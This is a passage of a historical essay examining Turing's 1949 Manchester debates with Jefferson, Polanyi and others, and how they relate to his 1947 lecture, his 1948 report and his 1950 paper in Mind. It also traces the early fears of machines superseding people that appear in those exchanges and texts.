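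The minutes show one exchange between Jefferson and Turing, consisting of a single question and answer. Gonçalves writes that they show none, and uses this as a reason for placing the two men's liveliest exchanges at another meeting in December. The exchange in the minutes is typical of both men. Jefferson looked for things that people do and machines do not, and here he objected to a machine because it did something he had not noticed people doing.

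### Two kinds of rule

Someone asked Turing for details of this going back, but the minutes give none. Newman thought the matter had more to do with lines of conduct than with logic alone. Turing then tried to return to the point. He had in mind a machine that takes problems as its objectives and deals with them by rules different from the objective. He referred to Polanyi's distinction between following rules one knows about and mechanically following rules one knows nothing about.

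In the next entry, which is puzzling as it stands, Polanyi "tries to identify" the rules of a logical system with those that determine our own behaviour, "and these are quite different things". Polanyi could hardly have equated the two while denying that they were the same. Blum suspects that a name has dropped out, and that the entry should read that Polanyi says Turing tries to identify them. This fits what Polanyi believed. But the sentence might also be the end of Turing's remark, in which he was complaining about Polanyi. A year later Turing did accuse people who argued as Polanyi did of confusing rules that we follow with laws that govern our bodies. We can't tell from the typescript which man was accusing the other, but both seem to have thought the distinction important and believed that the other was neglecting it.

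Emmet now said that the vital difference seemed to be that a machine is not conscious. Blum notes that in a 1947 lecture Emmet had discussed Samuel Alexander's view that mind is a structure of processes in the nerves, and that consciousness is a new quality which appears when those processes are organised in a certain way. Anyone who holds this view has to ask whether a machine could have the right organisation, and cannot rule it out merely because the machine has no nerves.

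Turing answered with the example of an addition sum on the blackboard. He said he might work it out consciously or by habit, but either way he would be using some method of adding while a mechanism in his nerves worked without his being conscious of it. He wanted to distinguish the method, which a person can explain (how he carries the one, for example), from what his brain cells do meanwhile, which he cannot explain.

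People have both unconscious mechanisms and conscious minds, so the presence of an unconscious mechanism does not count against a conscious mind. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a thing run by mechanism cannot be conscious, but it does not explain how conscious addition differs from habitual addition, or show whether a machine could ever add consciously. Gonçalves interprets Turing as placing consciousness in the choice of a method, which would make it something a machine might have. The minutes are too brief to support this interpretation, as they do not record Turing speaking of choosing a method.

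### Whether a mind can be specified

Polanyi took Turing to be suggesting that even the semantic function, by which a person gives symbols their meaning, could in the end be specified. Polanyi disagreed, saying that a machine is fully specifiable, "while a mind is not".

Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has specified it yet. He said that nobody could discover what programme someone had put into even "quite a simple machine", and that the same is true of the brain. It therefore does not follow, he argued, that the mind is unspecifiable. This last sentence is typed so faintly in the minutes that Hodges writes it out for his readers.

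Polanyi answered that one cannot decide logical problems by empirical methods. He held that we cannot specify the mind by any terms we use to specify its operations, because those terms bring in elements that are themselves unspecified and, to that extent, unspecifiable. Turing took this to mean that "my mind as I know it cannot be compared to a machine". Polanyi said that accepting someone as a person implies accepting unspecified functions. An unnamed speaker then asked for clarification of the point about undiscoverable programmes. No answer is recorded, and the discussion returned to memory.

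The listener had good reason to ask. Turing's claim sounds false because an engineer can read the contents of a computer's store and copy out the programme. Turing clarified his meaning a year later in *Mind*, where he described a small programme he had set up on the Manchester computer using 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, the machine returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the results to predict the answer for a number not yet tried.

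The arithmetic supports Turing's claim. There are ten million billion sixteen-figure numbers, counting those that begin with noughts, and trying them all at two seconds each would take more than 600 million years. In the thousand years that Turing allowed as a reasonable time, a questioner could try only about one number in 630,000, so he would have to work out the rule rather than list the answers.

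Yet the replies should, in principle, be enough to identify the programme. If Turing's units were binary digits, the number of possible programmes of that size has about 300 figures. Each reply rules out nearly all the remaining programmes, because they would have given a different number, so twenty or so replies should leave only the right programme and any others that behave just like it. But nobody could check so many candidates, so a person who sees only the replies has no practical way to find the programme, even though it is short and determines every reply.

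Turing used the example in his reply to what he called the argument from informality of behaviour. As he put it, roughly, a man who ran his whole life by fixed rules would be a mere machine, but nobody has such rules, so men are not machines. This is as invalid as arguing that dogs have four legs and a cat is not a dog, so a cat does not have four legs.

Turing then tried to repair the argument by replacing rules of conduct with laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". He thought that being governed by complete laws of this kind was the same as being some sort of machine, so if there were no such laws, men would not be machines. But we cannot establish that there are none, because we can look for them only by observation, and we never reach a point at which we can say that we have searched enough. For example, an observer could study the Manchester programme's replies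 for centuries, find no law, and wrongly conclude that there was none.

Gonçalves traces this part of the 1950 paper to the exchange with Polanyi about the two kinds of rule. Turing names nobody there and doubts that anyone put the argument quite as he did. But the dispute about specifying the mind is even closer to the passage, since the undiscoverable programme appears in both. Turing may have thought of the sixteen-figure example because someone at the seminar had asked him to explain himself.

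### What each man meant by "specify"

Turing treated the specification of a mind as something to look for. A full account of how a brain produces what it does might exist, and our failure so far to find it doesn't prove that there isn't one. His reply is decisive against anyone who argued from that failure. It doesn't show that the brain has a programme, but he claimed only that the opposite conclusion "does not follow".

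Polanyi used "specify" to mean setting something out in explicit terms, and he thought that a mind would always be needed to understand those terms. His argument therefore did not rest on past failures to specify the mind. Suppose a physiologist listed everything that each cell in a brain does when its owner understands a sentence. Polanyi could accept the whole list and still say that understanding is not on it, and that the reader has to supply this from his own experience. In a later comment on the minutes, Mays made the related criticism that Turing was identifying the mind with the brain, while Polanyi called only the mind unspecifiable.

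Turing was talking about what an observer could find out, and Polanyi about what any description could express. Turing's remark about "my mind as I know it" suggests that he had begun to see this difference.

Even so, Turing's reply weakens the other half of Polanyi's contrast. A machine is fully specifiable to people who have its plans and programme, but it may be as obscure as a brain to someone who has only its replies. Polanyi was comparing machines as their makers know them with minds, which nobody knows as a maker would. Young had pointed out this difference at the start of the evening. An engineer who read out the digits in the store of a machine that had taught itself to converse would have specified it completely, but might not know what any of them meant. Polanyi would then have to explain why the missing meaning shows that the man has a mind, but not that the machine has one.

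Polanyi went on using "unspecifiable" in his own way in his later work. Gonçalves quotes his statement in *Personal Knowledge* that "no unspecifiable skill or connoisseurship can be fed into a machine". This is true if a programmer has to write the skill down first, but not obviously true of a machine that learns.

The recorded discussion ended more peaceably. Turing asked Young what could serve as model cells in a machine built to imitate nerves, and Young offered diagrams of nerve cells in star-shaped arrangements. Hodges connects this exchange with the work on biological form that Turing was about to begin. According to Boden's history of cognitive science, as quoted by O'Hanrahan, Turing persuaded none of the philosophers on the main question.

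### No talk of machines taking over

Nobody in the minutes speaks of machines surpassing people, taking control or putting anyone out of work. Nor does anyone raise the subject of hostile machines, which Trethowan had warned *Times* readers about four months earlier, or the worries about politics and religion from Jefferson's lecture. Emmet asked whether there were limits to what a machine could do, and someone asked about giving a machine a purpose. These questions could have led to both subjects, but the replies were about how machines and brains work.

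How much this proves depends on how much the note-taker left out. The first session must have lasted far longer than its five entries suggest, and the minutes record only "much discussion" between Turing and Young at the end, without details. Polanyi later remembered a communication by Turing about Gödel sentences, which the minutes don't mention. The note-taker could easily have left out an aside about clever machines getting out of control too.

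The note-taker wrote down a joke about mathematicians, the memory span of an octopus and a sum that stops a brain wave, and would surely have noted a claim by Turing, the Deputy Director of the computing laboratory, that machines would one day be in charge, let alone a long argument about it. Gonçalves reasons the same way about tests of machine intelligence, which he thinks were too important for the minutes to omit if anyone had discussed them. But he also believes, based on Polanyi's book, that Turing talked about chess that day, and the minutes do not mention chess either. These two views are consistent only if chess was a passing example, which it may have been.

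The danger from machines was therefore probably not a topic of the October seminar. The minutes do not record whether anyone mentioned it in passing or over a meal between the sessions, or what Turing privately thought about it. The seminar was about whether a machine could have a mind. People who doubted that had little reason to ask what such a machine would do to them, and Turing, who believed it could, spent the evening answering their objections.

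## Letters, recollections and pencil marks

These men probably argued about minds and machines again in 1949, after the October seminar. Jonathan Swinton found a Christmas greeting from Jules Yule Bogue among the papers of Warren McCulloch, an American neurologist and a leading figure in cybernetics. Bogue ran ICI's drugs division and was a neighbour of Newman's. In *Manchester minds and MIT ones*, Swinton transcribes Bogue's account of "an amusing evening discussion" a few days earlier with Turing (whom he called "Thuring"), Williams, Newman, Polanyi, Jefferson and Young. Bogue joked that an electronic analyser and a digital computer "might have sorted the arguments out a bit".

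### The case for a December meeting

Bogue was present and wrote within days, so the card is good evidence that most of the group met again. Bogue would not have described 27 October as a few days ago in a Christmas card. The attendees also differed from October's, since Williams came this time and Bogue does not mention Emmet.

The year is less certain than the season. Swinton prints no date, and *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) gives "c. December, 1949" without explaining the choice of year. The natural guess is the Christmas after the seminar.

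Bogue may have been at the October seminar too. The minutes list a man from ICI as "Hewell (?)", who talked about brain recordings and put forward a theory of memory that the note-taker credited to McCulloch. Bogue worked for ICI and corresponded with McCulloch, and his middle name, Yule, sounds much like "Hewell". This is only a guess, as the note-taker was unsure of the name, but it would explain how a manager from a drugs firm was invited in December.

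Gonçalves supports the December date with a recollection of Jefferson's, which he cites from Lyn Irvine's foreword to *Alan M. Turing* (2012), a biography by Turing's mother, Sara, first published in 1959. Jefferson remembered that after a meeting in the philosophy department, Turing came to his house for dinner to talk to him and Young, then cycled home after midnight "through the same winter's rain". Gonçalves argues that October is in autumn, so the dinner must have followed a meeting in late December.

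A single adjective is weak evidence for December. Jefferson was writing after Turing's death, at least four and a half years after the dinner, and he might have remembered a wet Manchester night at the end of October as wintry. Young attended both meetings, so his presence at the dinner doesn't help to date it. Jefferson mentioned the philosophy department, where the October seminar took place, while Bogue didn't say where he and the others met. Jefferson's recollection therefore fits October at least as well as December.

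The October minutes record Turing's answer to Jefferson about mathematicians, so Gonçalves's other argument, that they show no exchange between the two men, is wrong. The exchange is short, but so is everything else in the minutes, and its brevity cannot show that a livelier argument took place on another evening.

The only remaining evidence is the card. It makes a further discussion around Christmas 1949 very likely, but doesn't confirm Gonçalves's assumption that it was a second session of Emmet's seminar. The card doesn't record what the arguments were about either, though Bogue's joke suggests that computers came into them. Nobody has produced minutes of the evening, so we can't tell whether anyone talked about machines getting out of control.

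Gonçalves thinks the confusion Bogue joked about may explain why Turing later offered the imitation game "as a basis for discussion". In the 1950 paper, however, Turing used those words about one group of opponents, those who held the mathematical objection, and he expected most of them to accept the game on that basis. The remark fits Polanyi, but it is not evidence about the confusion that evening.

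### Turing's copy of the lecture

Turing's offprint of Jefferson's lecture has heavy pencil lines beside two passages. One is the sonnet passage, which Turing quoted in 1950. The other is Jefferson's summary of Descartes on automata and speech. Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*, reports finding this second line when he examined the paper itself and not just the online image. Whoever drew it pressed so hard that the dent goes through five pages.

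Abramson attributes the pencil lines to Turing because the archive's notes from the time of the donation do so. The notes are probably right, but Robin Gandy, Turing's friend and only doctoral student, could also have drawn them. Gandy had the offprint for about forty years, and according to the Turing Archive it came from his executor in May 1996. He took over the editing of Turing's papers in 1963 and later wrote about the 1950 article. An editor might well have marked the passage that Turing quoted, so the quotation proves that Turing had read the passage but not that he drew the lines. He would also have come across the passage on Descartes four pages earlier.

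No document shows when Turing acquired the offprint. He had known of the lecture since *The Times* asked him about it in June, though Gonçalves wrote in his earlier article that Jefferson must have drawn Turing's attention to it at the December meeting. In 2024 Gonçalves said more cautiously that Jefferson may have handed over the offprint that evening. The archive envelope also contains Jefferson's September 1949 article on Descartes. If Jefferson gave Turing both together, he did so in September or later, so October is as likely as December.

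The philosopher Daniel Dennett had suggested in 1985 that Descartes might have inspired Turing. The line beside the Descartes passage gave Abramson evidence that Turing had at least come across the idea before he wrote his paper. Abramson concludes that Descartes's test helped Turing form his own, and may even have given him the whole idea.

Abramson also thinks Descartes's and Turing's tests give the same kind of assurance. Descartes called it "morally impossible" for a machine to match human reason in every circumstance of life. By moral certainty he meant certainty good enough for ordinary life. For example, people who have never been to Rome do not doubt that it is a town in Italy, although everyone who told them so could have been lying. On this reading, free conversation would be very strong evidence that a machine had a mind, but not proof. Abramson grants that Turing is unlikely to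 have known Descartes's technical sense of the phrase, so the similarity does not show that Turing borrowed the idea.

In the first of the two marked passages, Jefferson endorses Descartes's test of speech, but in the second he also demands feelings, so even perfect speech would not be enough. Abramson calls this an inconsistency. Turing quoted only the second passage and answered it with his dialogue about the sonnet, in effect holding Jefferson to the standard that Jefferson had taken from Descartes.

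Descartes's version has no third player, no hidden contestants and no impersonation. His influence could explain why Turing chose conversation, but it could hardly explain the rest of the game.

### Gandy's recollection and Mays's rejected reply

Gandy's recollection of the 1950 paper appeared in 1996. He wrote that Turing intended the paper "not so much as a penetrating contribution to philosophy but as propaganda", to persuade philosophers, mathematicians and scientists that computers were more than calculating engines. Turing wrote it quickly and with enjoyment, unlike his mathematical papers, and read passages aloud to Gandy "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle".

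Gandy heard the readings himself, so there is little reason to doubt that Turing giggled. His account of Turing's purpose is an interpretation, made in old age, more than forty years later, by someone who had been close to Turing. The paper partly supports it. Near the end, Turing says that two of his paragraphs are not offered as convincing arguments and calls them "recitations tending to produce belief".

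Dennett called Turing's test "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking", whereas the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called it "a joke, sort of". Gandy's recollection is compatible with both opinions, because Turing could have enjoyed campaigning for a test that he believed in. Gonçalves identifies the people Turing wanted to persuade as Hartree, Polanyi and Jefferson. All three would certainly have been among them, but Gandy named nobody, and his phrase "philosophers and mathematicians and scientists" describes almost all the likely readers of *Mind*.

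Wolfe Mays gave his account of the paper's reception even later, in *My Reply to Turing* (2001). As Gonçalves reports it, Mays's reply, which Ryle rejected, would have appeared in the same issue as Turing's paper, October 1950. If Mays remembered correctly, he knew by that summer what Turing had written, and readers nearly had a rebuttal from Manchester alongside it.

The version that Mays published in 1952 suggests what Ryle may have disliked. Mays cited a dictionary definition that contrasts a machine with a being that has life, consciousness and will. He complained of "the paradoxical Frankenstein nature of the machine-mind" and proposed calling such devices robots, or using the neutral word "artifice". He was objecting to the joining of two words that he thought did not belong together, but a reader could take the allusion as a warning, because Frankenstein's creature turns on its maker.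 It is unclear whether the allusion was in the 1950 draft. If Mays added it afterwards, it cannot have influenced what Turing said on the radio in May 1951.

### What they said of each other

Jefferson wrote to Turing on 10 March 1951 to congratulate him on his election to the Royal Society. He trusted that Turing's valves were all "glowing with satisfaction" and signalling messages that seemed to Turing to mean pleasure and pride, and he added, "but don't be deceived!" Gonçalves, who prints the letter, takes this as a jab at Turing's supposed behaviourism, the view that a mind is nothing more than the behaviour it produces.

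In his lecture Jefferson had said that a machine could signal pleasure without feeling it, and in the letter he jokingly pretended that this was Turing's own condition. The joke has a flaw. If the messages seem to Turing to mean pleasure, he already has some inner experience, and a being without any could not be deceived about its feelings. Jefferson wrote the letter nine weeks before the BBC broadcast Turing's "Can Digital Computers Think?", so the two were on friendly terms that spring and still teasing each other about consciousness. The letter as Gonçalves quotes it does not mention machines surpassing anyone.

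Turing was less kind about Jefferson in private. According to Hodges, he called Jefferson an "old bumbler" who had never grasped the idea of the mind as a machine. Hodges was reporting what Turing used to say and does not seem to have had it in writing. A letter Turing wrote to his friend Norman Routledge in about mid-February 1952 is better evidence. In it he said that Jefferson "certainly was rather disappointing" in the BBC discussion that January.

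Turing was by then facing prosecution for his relationship with another man. In the same letter he told Routledge he feared that some people would use a syllogism in future: "Turing believes machines think. Turing lies with men. Therefore machines do not think." The joke is that the conclusion doesn't follow. He expected people to reject his opinions because of his private life, without answering them.

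The complaint that Jefferson had not understood Turing has some support. In a speech in Manchester in 1953, Jefferson said that people like Turing "believe that we have no right to deny self-consciousness to the machines", because the machines can make choices. In *Mind*, Turing had argued that a machine that answered searching questions well would give us the same grounds for crediting it with thought as other people do. He had not argued from the ability to make choices, which even the Baby had in a simple form.

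In two letters from about June 1951, Turing explained his view to a sympathetic colleague, the computer scientist Beatrice Worsley. He told her that nobody would succeed in trying to "draw any sharp line between what machine and brain can do". He had said much the same to *The Times* about sonnets, but to Worsley he added reservations. He thought the difference was largely one of quantity, and that a machine might need more storage "than we shall ever have", or people might have the storage and never find the right programme. He also thought that nobody would ever make a man that way, and that the result would "just be another species of the thinking genus".

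In that last sentence Turing concedes a point to Jefferson. A machine without glands or a human upbringing would not be a man, and Turing did not say that it would. He denied only that thinking belongs to one species. He wrote the letter within a few weeks of the May broadcast, and was evidently thinking of machines as a possible species alongside our own, not just as better calculators.

After Turing's death Jefferson remembered him with affection. In a letter to Sara Turing on 18 December 1954, he called her son "a sort of scientific Shelley", whose genius flared because he had never quite grown up. Gonçalves interprets the comparison politically, since Shelley was a radical who imagined the overthrow of tyrants, but concedes that Jefferson may not have seen this implication. The rest of the description makes it doubtful that Jefferson intended it. He called Turing childlike, unconventional,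 absent-minded and "unversed in worldly ways", which is how a surgeon of 68 might describe a brilliant, impractical younger friend to the man's mother. The letter is therefore poor evidence of Turing's politics.

### Where the imitation game came from

Turing described a test like the imitation game in his 1948 report, a year before the quarrel to which several historians trace the game. In that test, a chess player tries to work out whether his unseen opponent is a man or a set of rules for playing chess. The quarrel can therefore explain at most why Turing replaced chess with conversation and introduced a man pretending to be a woman.

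In his 2019 book, Swinton wrote that "Jefferson's obtuseness" provoked Turing into developing the test. On his web page he says only that the obtuseness of one participant, whom he does not name, "may well have" provoked the paper. He gives no evidence for either version. An online bibliography of medical history, *The mind of mechanical man*, updated in June 2026, likewise says that Jefferson's lecture inspired Turing's paper. The lecture undoubtedly supplied one section of the paper, where Turing quotes it and answers Jefferson by name, but that doesn't show that it gave him the idea for the game.

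Hodges wrote in 2009 that Polanyi encouraged Turing to publish his views. Both this and Swinton's claim could be true, because encouraging Turing to publish is different from giving him the idea. In his biography, Hodges had also looked for the game's origin in Turing's character. The contestant, who sits alone in a room and deals with the world only by teleprinter, seemed to him to live as Turing would ideally have liked to. This is a sympathetic guess that no document could confirm or refute.

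Gonçalves has the fullest theory, which reads the paper as replies to Hartree, Polanyi and Jefferson. This is largely documented for the objections that Turing discusses. He cites Hartree's book and Jefferson's lecture, and two of the objections closely match Polanyi's arguments, although he never names Polanyi. But Polanyi was not the only possible source. Gonçalves points out that Turing had taken part in similar debates at the Moral Sciences Club in Cambridge before and after the war.

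Gonçalves has to rely on inference for the design of the game. He believes that Turing gave up chess because Polanyi dismissed it in October as something a machine could play by fixed rules. His evidence is that Polanyi's remark about routine chess in *Personal Knowledge* comes two sentences after the sentence with the footnote on the seminar. But Polanyi does not say that Turing talked about chess at the seminar or that he answered Turing there, so he may have first made the remark when he wrote the book.

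Turing did not really give up chess, either. One of the specimen questions in the 1950 paper is a chess problem, and at the end he suggests chess as one possible place to start teaching machines. His 1948 report suggests a simpler explanation for the change. He wrote there that learning languages would be the most impressive achievement, as "the most human of these activities", but that it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and movement to be practicable. In 1950 he was asking what an imaginable computer might do, so he no longer needed a task he could attempt with the equipment at hand. He had already told a reporter in 1946 that it might one day be as easy to ask a machine a question as to ask a man.

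Gonçalves also traces the second contestant in the game to Jefferson's pair of tortoises, because in both cases a genuine member of a kind is paired with an impostor. He notes that none of Turing's later tests has such a contestant. To support his view that the game answers Jefferson on sex hormones, he adds that Turing, as a homosexual man, must have been sure that hormones did not dictate how men and women behave. Abramson, by contrast, finds ample evidence that gender played no part in the version with a computer.

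The offprint does little to support Gonçalves. Abramson reports heavy lines only on page 1106, marking Descartes on speech, and page 1110, marking Jefferson on the sonnet. If Turing drew these lines, he drew none by Jefferson's remarks on the tortoise and on sex hormones, which are on page 1107. He may still have noticed those remarks, since people do not mark everything that strikes them.

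## What Turing wrote in 1947, 1948 and 1950

Turing spoke about machines that could do educated people's work in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society on 20 February 1947, more than two years before Jefferson's lecture. He returned to the subject in his 1948 report, "Intelligent Machinery". Copeland printed both texts in full in *The Essential Turing* (Turing, 2004). The quarrel of 1949 cannot have been the source of the ideas in these texts, though it may have influenced the changes Turing made when he took them up again in 1950.

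### The lecture of February 1947

Most of the lecture was about the design of the ACE, especially its memory. Near the end, Turing discussed the people who would work with it. He expected the ACE to do the work of about 10,000 "computers", a word that still often meant people who did calculations. He said large-scale calculation by hand would die out, but the machine would need a great number of able mathematicians to prepare its problems.

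Turing divided the machine's future staff into "masters" and "servants". The masters would plan its programs, which he called instruction tables. The servants would feed it cards, collect data and make repairs. In time, he said, the machine would take over the work of both. Mechanical limbs and sense organs would replace the servants. For example, a curve-following device could replace the "girls" who read values off curves and punched them on cards. The masters would lose their work more gradually, because once a technique became routine, someone could write a program for it.

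Turing thought that the masters might try to keep their jobs by surrounding their work with mystery and making excuses, "couched in well chosen gibberish", whenever anyone made "dangerous suggestions". He called such a reaction "a very real danger". The suggestions would be dangerous to the masters' jobs. Turing worried that the masters might succeed in protecting those jobs, and he did not mention any danger from the machine.

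Gonçalves thinks the dangerous suggestions would come from intelligent machines, but a proposal to automate a master's job would more naturally come from a person, such as Turing himself. Gonçalves also believes Turing hoped machines would take power from intellectuals in high positions and spread it through society. In the lecture, Turing told a room of mathematicians that he expected educated people to defend their position with bad arguments, but he did not say what he hoped would happen to their power.

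Hodges connects the remark about gibberish with a November 1946 letter in *The Times* from Sir Charles Darwin, director of the National Physical Laboratory and grandson of the naturalist. Darwin wrote that a large part of the brain is an unconscious automatic machine, and that this was the only part anyone could hope to imitate. He said the new machines would "in no way replace thought". Turing, who worked for Darwin, contradicted him in public three months later. The connection is plausible, but Turing named nobody, and Darwin was not a master in the lecture's sense because he did not plan instruction tables. If Darwin did provoke the remark, he did so long before Jefferson joined the dispute.

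Turing then answered Hartree's claim, made in the same month as Darwin's letter, that computing machines can do only what people instruct them to do. He agreed that the builders meant to treat the machines "as slaves" at first, giving them only jobs that someone had thought out in detail and that the user fully understood. But he asked whether people must always use machines in this way. He imagined a machine that could change its own instruction tables when there was good reason. After some time, its instructions might have "altered out of all recognition", and it might get the desired results much more efficiently. Nobody would have foreseen this progress. Turing compared the machine to a pupil who had learnt much from his master and added much more by his own work, and thought people would have to call the machine intelligent.

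Turing's word "slaves" described a way of using machines in which the user understands what is happening, and did not refer to rebellion. He proposed giving up some of that understanding to get a machine that could improve its own methods. In June 1949 Lyn Irvine reported his remark that people would one day "have lost track" of how the machine worked. The date of that conversation is unknown, but the lecture shows that Turing had reached much the same idea by February 1947, so he did not need Jefferson or Trethowan to suggest it.

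Turing had probably put the idea in writing even earlier, in a letter to Ashby that Copeland dates to before October 1947 and probably to 1946. He wrote that the ACE would at first be uncritical and without originality, but that nothing in its construction obliged people to keep using it that way. He said it could also try out variations in its behaviour and accept or reject them.

In his 1947 lecture, Turing expected only modest progress in the near future. He guessed that a human brain could store about 10 billion binary digits, while the ACE's main memory would hold about 200,000, which he compared to the memory of a minnow. He thought a few million might be enough for real progress in a limited field such as chess. He also asked people not to expect too much originality from a machine, because "no man adds very much to the body of knowledge". Nothing in the lecture suggests that machines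 would become more intelligent than people.

### The report of 1948

Turing wrote "Intelligent Machinery" for Darwin after a year's leave in Cambridge. It opens with five reasons why people assume that machinery cannot be intelligent. The first two concern people's attitudes to intelligent machines. The other three concern the limits of earlier machines, Gödel's theorem, and the belief that any intelligence in a machine belongs to its maker. Turing answered the last by returning to the example of the pupil, whose teacher does not claim credit for the pupil's discoveries.

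The first was an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have "any rivals in intellectual power". Turing thought this was as common among intellectual people as among others, and added that "they have more to lose". He wrote that even those who admitted the possibility agreed it would be "very disagreeable" if it came about.

He compared this with the possibility that another animal species might supersede us. People would dislike that almost as much, but nobody could dispute that it was possible in theory. Our dislike of the idea is no evidence that cleverer animals could never exist, so disliking the idea of clever machines is no evidence against them either. The argument doesn't show that machines can be intelligent.

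With this comparison Turing went further than he had in 1947, because a species that supersedes us takes our place, which a rival may not do. He did not say how machines might do this or what would happen to people afterwards. Gonçalves sees in the comparison the central idea of *Erewhon*, that machines are a kind of species and may evolve beyond us. Turing may well have had the novel in mind, since his mother remembered that he was particularly fond of it in his late teens. But he did not mention it in the report, and anyone familiar with evolution could have made the comparison without having read Butler.

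The second reason was a religious belief that trying to build such machines was "a sort of Promethean irreverence". In Greek myth, Prometheus stole fire from the gods for mankind, so the charge is that the builders would be seizing a power that belongs to God.

According to Gonçalves, the first objection concerns whether intelligent machines could exist and the second whether anyone ought to build them. This distinction reveals a weakness in Turing's list. A believer may think it wrong to build an intelligent machine without thinking it impossible. The fear of rivals also bears on whether to build one. If it would be very disagreeable for machines to supersede us, that is a reason not to build them, but not a reason to think that nobody could.

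Turing called both objections "purely emotional", meaning that they expressed feelings about intelligent machines and gave no evidence about whether such machines were possible. He wrote that the objections did not really need an answer. He doubted that any argument would overcome them, though he thought actual machines might have some effect.

Still, he gave the feelings some weight. He wrote that "we" are bound to feel "rather uneasy about the whole project" in so far as such arguments influence us, and that nobody could wholly ignore them, because the idea of intelligence "is itself emotional rather than mathematical". At the end of the report he explained that whether we call something intelligent depends partly on our own state of mind and training. On this view, we are not tempted to think something intelligent when we can explain and predict what it does. One man may therefore see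 intelligence in a machine while another, who has found out its rules, sees none.

Turing also described how a person might train a machine by reward and punishment:

1. The machine starts with an incomplete table of behaviour.
2. When it comes to a gap in the table, it chooses between two alternatives at random and enters the choice provisionally.
3. A "pain" signal from the teacher cancels all the provisional entries, and a "pleasure" signal makes them permanent.

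Turing worked through an example on paper and turned it into a universal machine. But he had to study its behaviour over thousands of steps before he could train it, and he admitted that the method was not much like teaching a child.

Turing ultimately wanted more than a universal machine, which does whatever its instructions tell it to do. He joked that a person like that would obey "the most ridiculous orders unflinchingly" and then sink into a coma. He thought intelligence required initiative as well as discipline. One way to add initiative was to let the machine make more and more of its own decisions until nobody needed to intervene, when it would have "grown up". Turing was thus proposing that people deliberately and gradually give up detailed control. He did not discuss what a grown-up machine might aim at, or whether its teachers could take control back.

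The only physical danger he mentioned was from a different project. He imagined replacing every part of a man with machinery, including cameras for eyes and motors for limbs. To learn for itself, this huge machine would have to roam the countryside, and "the danger to the ordinary citizen would be serious". He did not explain the danger, but the machine's size suggests he meant accidents. He rejected the plan because it would be slow and impracticable. He also acknowledged that the creature would have no contact with "food, sex, sport and many other things" that interest people, a year before Jefferson said that no mechanism could be charmed by sex.

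In an interview in June 1949, *The Times* quoted Turing as saying that the machine might "eventually compete on equal terms" with the human intellect. The reporter probably took his words down correctly, since Turing had used the same phrase in his 1948 report. He wrote there that nobody could fairly ask a newly built machine to "compete on equal terms" with a university graduate.

By the summer of 1948, before the quarrel of 1949, Turing had written that machines might rival people in intellect, that educated people had a selfish reason to resist this, and that others would object on religious grounds. His critics could not have read these ideas, because the report was not published until 1968 and the lecture was not published until 1986.

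Turing did not state in either the lecture or the report that machines would take control. The closest he came in the lecture was to say that the calculator would "take over the functions" of masters and servants, which is about jobs. The closest he came in the report was the comparison with another species.

### The two objections in 1950

Turing used both objections again in his paper in *Mind*, but reversed their order and named them. He called the religious one the theological objection. It holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to every man and woman but not to any animal or machine, and that animals and machines therefore cannot think.

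Turing rejected all of this, but he answered it in religious terms. He thought it limited God's power, since God could give an elephant a soul if he wished, presumably along with a brain good enough to use it. The same would hold for a machine, and its builders would no more usurp God's power to create souls than parents do when they have children. In both cases people would only be providing "mansions for the souls that He creates". Turing added that theological arguments had a poor record, and recalled their use against Galileo.

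This is a fair answer to someone who says that God could not give a machine a soul, but it gives a believer no reason to think that God would. The comparison with parents is also doubtful, because many believers hold that God told people to have children but know of no similar instruction about machines.

The "heads in the sand" objection is that the consequences of thinking machines would be "too dreadful", so people should hope and believe that machines cannot think. Turing traced this to a wish to believe that man is superior to the rest of creation. He wrote that it would be best to show that man is necessarily superior, because then he would be in no danger of "losing his commanding position". Turing suspected that the same wish made the theological argument popular. He again thought no refutation was necessary and suggested consolation instead, perhaps from the idea that souls pass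 from one body to another.

| | Report of 1948 | Paper of 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Religious objection | It is irreverent to try to build intelligent machines | Machines cannot think because they have no souls |
| Reply to it | None needed | A reply in religious terms |
| Fear of machines | People do not want intellectual rivals | People dread the consequences and the loss of man's command |
| Intellectuals | As unwilling as others, with "more to lose" | Likely to feel strongly, because they value thinking more |
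| Other animals | Another species might supersede us | People like to think themselves superior to the rest of creation |

Turing changed the religious objection from a claim about what people ought to do into a claim about what is possible. The old charge of irreverence appears only in his reply. The change suits a paper that asks whether machines can think, so we don't need the 1949 controversy to explain it. Neither Jefferson's famous passage nor the known sentences of Trethowan's letter argue that machines cannot think because they lack souls, although Trethowan, as a monk, is an obvious person for Turing to have had in mind, and Jefferson had complained that the idea of thinking machines eroded religious belief.

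Turing's remark about intellectuals is stronger in 1950 than in 1948, possibly because of a year of argument with Jefferson and Polanyi, but milder than in his 1947 lecture. In the lecture he predicted that experts would talk gibberish to save their jobs, whereas in *Mind* in 1950 he said only that intellectuals were inclined to base their belief in human superiority on the power of thinking. Over the three texts his explanation shifted from self-interest towards pride, perhaps because he did not want to accuse the readers of a philosophy journal of protecting their salaries.

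The strongest evidence that the 1949 controversy influenced Turing is his new language about dread and command. In 1948 he had described the prospect of intellectual rivals only as "very disagreeable". Since then Trethowan had warned of hostile machines in *The Times*, and the *British Medical Journal* had ridiculed the idea that machines would "rule their makers". If Turing had read either, he had good reason to describe the fear in stronger terms. But the new wording could also have come from his own remark about another species, since a species that supersedes us would presumably take our commanding position.

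Turing's bibliography in *Mind* raises the same difficulty. As Gonçalves notes, it includes "The Book of the Machines", the part of *Erewhon* in which Butler set out the case against machines. Trethowan had mentioned Butler's Erewhonians in a letter sixteen months before, but if Turing's mother remembered correctly, her son had known the novel since his teens, so the letter could at most have reminded him of it.

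Gonçalves also points out that Turing put his statement of the "heads in the sand" objection in quotation marks, but not his statement of the theological one. Turing was giving the words of an imaginary opponent, and did not himself say that man would lose his command. He ended the paper with his own hope that machines would eventually compete with men "in all purely intellectual fields".

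## The 1951 talks compared with the exchanges of 1949

On 15 May 1951, seven months after Turing's paper appeared in *Mind*, the BBC broadcast his talk "Can Digital Computers Think?", in which he said that machines might become more intelligent than people. In "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", which he wrote for the '51 Society, he said that machines could be expected to take control. Both talks contain phrases that recall the exchanges of 1949, but most of those phrases also have an older source.

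### The radio talk

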